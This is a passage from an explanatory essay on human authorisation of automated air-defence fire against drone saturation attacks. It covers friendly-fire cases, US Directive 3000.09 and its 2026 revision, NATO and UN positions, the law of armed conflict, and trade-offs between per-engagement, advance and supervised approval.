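Such mistakes also happen between forces of the same service or nationality. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and CENTCOM preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The pilot survived. The Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

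### When a miss makes the next false alarm likelier

Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when the F-15Es were shot down, a day after the deaths at Port Shuaiba. No evidence shows that this influenced whoever fired. But a commander who has just lost people to a drone may well tell crews to shoot sooner, which would be the wrong response to a miss like the one at Port Shuaiba.

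A firing threshold applies only to objects that the defence is tracking. Lowering it from 90 to 50 per cent does not help against an untracked drone, but it exposes to fire every friendly aircraft that the system rates between 50 and 90 per cent likely to be hostile. A lower threshold would help if the defence had tracked the drone and wrongly treated it as harmless. Commanders therefore need to know whether the defence tracked the drone before they change the rules.

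Better sensors would directly address the failure to detect a drone, but they would also create more identification work. A radar sensitive enough to pick up a low-flying Shahed will also show more birds, small boats and friendly drones, and software or a person has to identify each one, possibly in the middle of a raid.

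## Rules on who may authorise an engagement

The United States does not require a person to approve every shot, although its officials sometimes say it does. Its main policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator can exercise that judgement by looking at a track seconds before a shot, or a commander can do so hours earlier by deciding where and when an automatic weapon may fire.

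Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive contains the phrase "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel in the Pentagon's own counter-drone office who wrongly thought that the earlier version required a human in the loop. The confusion persists in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, in which a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how to get one approved.

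Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The objection is fair, but the wording is deliberate. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, wrote for CNAS (2023) that the phrase had been a central part of the American position at the United Nations, and that changing it would have been very significant.

### What the directive allows against a saturation attack

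A service that wants an autonomous weapon normally needs the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons if they engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and protect either an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

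The table applies the directive's categories to the arrangements in the time-budget example.

| Arrangement | Category in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each drone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Operator approves a particular group of drones | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Automatic fire with a veto, to protect a staffed base from saturation | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
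| Automatic fire within set limits, with nobody able to intervene | Autonomous | Yes |
| Automatic jamming that is non-lethal | Autonomous | No |

The first two rows apply only to weapons with no automatic mode. A weapon that has one counts as autonomous and needs the review unless an exemption applies.

A weapon whose operator approves a group of targets counts as semi-autonomous only if the group is specific, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than a model of aircraft. An operator who selects five Shaheds on the screen has chosen a specific group, but telling the system to shoot every Shahed that appears that night makes the weapon autonomous.

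The exemption for saturation attacks removes only the senior review. The weapon must still go through testing and a legal review, and its operators must have training that enables them to exercise judgement. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for non-exempt purposes.

Even so, the exemption is broad. The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation". It does not clearly limit automatic fire to uncrewed targets either, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but the directive sets no minimum time for examining each target. The veto arrangement in the time-budget example could qualify even though nobody examines 10 of the 20 drones.

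### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), which argues that the definitions need clarifying because people often confuse terms such as "operator-supervised". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may have changed.

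The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for respect for the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to a veto than to prior approval. It contains no instruction to keep or drop the phrase about human judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum's general aim as faster adoption of AI, with fewer of the previous administration's restrictions.

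It also bars companies from keeping the power to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes that dispute and a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" into law. This would make the first phrase harder for a future Pentagon to drop, but would not make it more precise. In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include limits on military AI in the final bill.

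A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The Patriot losses of 2003 support his concern, because a badly tested air defence system can endanger its own side's pilots.

According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Hegseth's guidance of November 2026 is meant to reform the long process of buying and fielding weapons that can stop drones. A unit may get its weapons sooner as a result, but it still needs separate rules on who may fire them.

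### NATO's planned defence zone

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is a plan for a largely automated defence zone along the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus. Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at NATO's land command, described it to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag in January 2026. Sensors on the ground, in the air and in space would share data with all the allies, and the weapons would include armed drones, semi-autonomous vehicles and automatic air defences. Lowin said that humans would always remain responsible for any decision to use weapons.

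Requiring a human to be responsible for an engagement is less strict than requiring a human to approve it. An operator who approves each target would meet the responsibility requirement, and so would one who approves a group of targets, or a commander who switches on an air defence zone for the night and takes responsibility for whatever it shoots. Lowin's statement does not specify which of these NATO intends, and neither does the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, which calls for "clear human responsibility" without fixing when a person must decide.

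The members also use different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". In a shared zone, a Polish battery might fire at a track supplied by an American radar and labelled by a British officer. The allies would need to agree on who approves that shot, because none of these phrases specifies it.

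### The UN talks, Washington and Beijing

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement, with a report due at the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text.

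That draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A commander could meet conditions like these without approving individual shots.

The Congressional Research Service reports that a growing number of states and organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. But any one member can block a treaty because decisions require consensus, and a new protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons could therefore be in force at the end of 2026, whatever the review conference decided.

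China has told the UN group that it considers some autonomous weapons unacceptable. In a 2022 paper it listed their characteristics, which include acting without any human intervention and being impossible to stop. An air defence system with a working off switch would probably not fit that description.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Neither Bessent's statement nor China's account specifies whether the human has to look at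 each target.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The existing law, much of it in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), applies to every weapon, automatic or not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its central principles as binding customary law. Defensive fire counts as an attack under the protocol, so shooting down a drone has to meet the same conditions as bombing a depot. The defender may aim only at military objectives, must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must not fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

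The decision to engage is easier when the target is an attacking drone, because it is a military objective, has nobody on board, and cannot surrender or be wounded. The defender does not have to judge whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, a judgement that many critics think machines make least reliably. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on target type, area and duration, and human supervision with time to intervene. A supervised gun that fires only at attack drones could meet those conditions.

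The concerns return when other aircraft might be present. An airliner is a civilian object carrying civilians, and the protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. A news crew's quadcopter is also legally protected, although shooting it down by mistake would destroy property rather than kill people. "Weapons free", which lets a unit fire at unidentified drones, is therefore hard to justify where civilian drones are common.

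The protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary, so mistaken fire on an ally's jet is generally handled under rules of engagement and military discipline. A battery could comply fully with the law that protects civilians and still shoot down three F-15Es. Lawful use is therefore too low a standard for deciding how much human approval an air defence needs.

Debris also falls on bystanders, and a drone may come down with its warhead intact. Suppose that in the time-budget example a housing estate lies under the drones' path between 5 and 3 kilometres from the defended site. An interceptor that reaches its target before second 40 scatters wreckage over the houses. An interceptor's flight takes 20 seconds, so the defence can avoid this by launching nothing before second 20. The operator can use those seconds to examine the first drones and still approve 10 engagements by second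 80, so the delay does not reduce the number of approvals. If houses surrounded the defended site, waiting would not work, and the commander would have to weigh the danger from wreckage against the danger from the drone's own warhead.

Jamming can cause the same harm, because a drone that loses its guidance may crash anywhere. The directive still exempts non-lethal jamming from senior review, even when no operator supervises it. The exemption makes sense over an empty range but less so over a city, where the harm a jammed drone does to people depends on what it is carrying.

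The law requires verification that is "feasible", which states generally understand as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. An operator with 8 seconds cannot be expected to verify a target as thoroughly as an intelligence officer with a day. But a commander can change some of those circumstances before the raid by adding a second operator, moving a radar forward or publishing the flight plan of every friendly jet. If feasibility depended only on those 8 seconds, an armed force could reduce its legal duties by preparing badly.

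### Approval of each engagement

If a person must approve every engagement, the operator has at least one chance to recognise each object before it is fired on. The operator may know that a jet is returning to base, or may see on camera that the software has misidentified something. The West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice when they could check it against a picture. The rule has few drawbacks on a quiet day, when most tracks are harmless and there is time to look.

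A raid can include more drones than an operator has time to assess. If 40 drones came in the time-budget example, an operator trying to approve every engagement would have 2 seconds for each, enough to read the word "hostile" and press a button. That would formally satisfy the rule, but it is what Bode and Watts mean by control that has become nominal.

If one of those 40 objects turns out to be an airliner, the operator is the obvious person to blame but may be the wrong one. A war crime generally requires intent or, on some views, recklessness, and an operator who relied on a tested system for 2 seconds would seldom meet that standard. Commanders may not be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility either, since it applies to crimes their subordinates commit and the operator may have committed none. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position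 a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The commander can still be directly answerable. Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the directive requires appropriate care from people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as from those who operate it. Whoever assigned one operator to a sector where 40 drones were likely to appear decided, in effect, that the operator would have 2 seconds for each. That person should have to justify the decision, and the state remains responsible for its forces' violations. The operator should answer for errors that could have been avoided in 2 seconds, such as ignoring a clear warning on the screen.

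Investigators can divide responsibility in this way only if the system records how long each track was displayed and what evidence the operator saw. Units also need procedures for this, and The Cove's article on command responsibility ends with five drafts because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

### Approval in advance, within limits

Others would have the commander authorise force before a weapon is deployed and leave the individual shots to the weapon. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that this prior decision is the judgement that counts, and that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. For example, nobody approves a homing missile again during its flight.

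Advance approval gives a commander time to check flight plans, ask neighbouring units what they will be flying, and have specialists test the software on the expected targets. It also makes clear who is accountable for the result, because one person signed the order. The directive supports part of this approach by requiring a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended or, if it cannot, to stop or request further input.

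The commentary's case is based partly on a possible war in the Pacific without reliable communications. That concern matters less for air defence if the operator sits close to the weapon.

The commander also approves a description of a target, and the wrong object may fit it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any hour that a friendly aircraft strays into the zone and matches the permitted target type. The risk is then 1 per cent for a one-hour order and nearly 10 per cent for a ten-hour order. Renewing the order every hour does not by itself reduce the total risk, but it gives the commander ten occasions to notice a changed flight plan and close the zone.

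Limits on target type have gaps too. An order to engage only objects flying below 250 kilometres an hour would protect most fighters, except near a runway, where they slow down to land. It would expose helicopters, and it would not cover the jet-powered Shaheds that Ukraine now faces. An operator would have to approve each of those individually, even though their speed leaves the least time to decide.

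### Supervised autonomy for saturation only

One compromise is for operators to approve each engagement until a raid exceeds what they can handle, after which the weapon fires by itself unless an operator vetoes it. The directive's exemption comes closest to this. The compromise limits automatic fire to the situation in which delay is most dangerous and any given track is most likely to be hostile.

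Starting with individual approval barely reduces the number of drones a person can examine. In the time-budget example, suppose the operator approves 5 drones in the first 40 seconds, sees that there is not enough time to approve the rest, and switches to automatic fire. The operator can examine 5 more before second 80, when the weapon engages the remaining 10. All 20 drones have an interceptor, and a person has examined 10 of them, the same number as if the veto had applied from the start. This works only if the defence can launch the last 10 interceptors almost together. If the switch takes 8 seconds, the operator examines 9 drones instead of 10.

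It is hard to decide when saturation has begun. If the limit is 10 drones, an attacker with 9 can add two cheap decoys and push the defence into automatic fire, perhaps while friendly jets are returning. A commander could also get used to declaring saturation early, since a drone that gets through is an immediate disaster, while a near miss with a friendly aircraft may go unnoticed. A fixed rule based on the number of tracks and their arrival times would guard against that habit but be easier for the enemy to exploit.

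Changing modes under pressure is itself dangerous, as the Patriot director's order to ready the launchers showed in 2003. A safer design would make the change a separate command, display the current mode prominently, and still require individual approval for each engagement wherever crewed aircraft are flying. Whoever gives that command should be accountable for engaging drones that nobody examines, while the operator should be accountable for decisions about drones they had time to judge.
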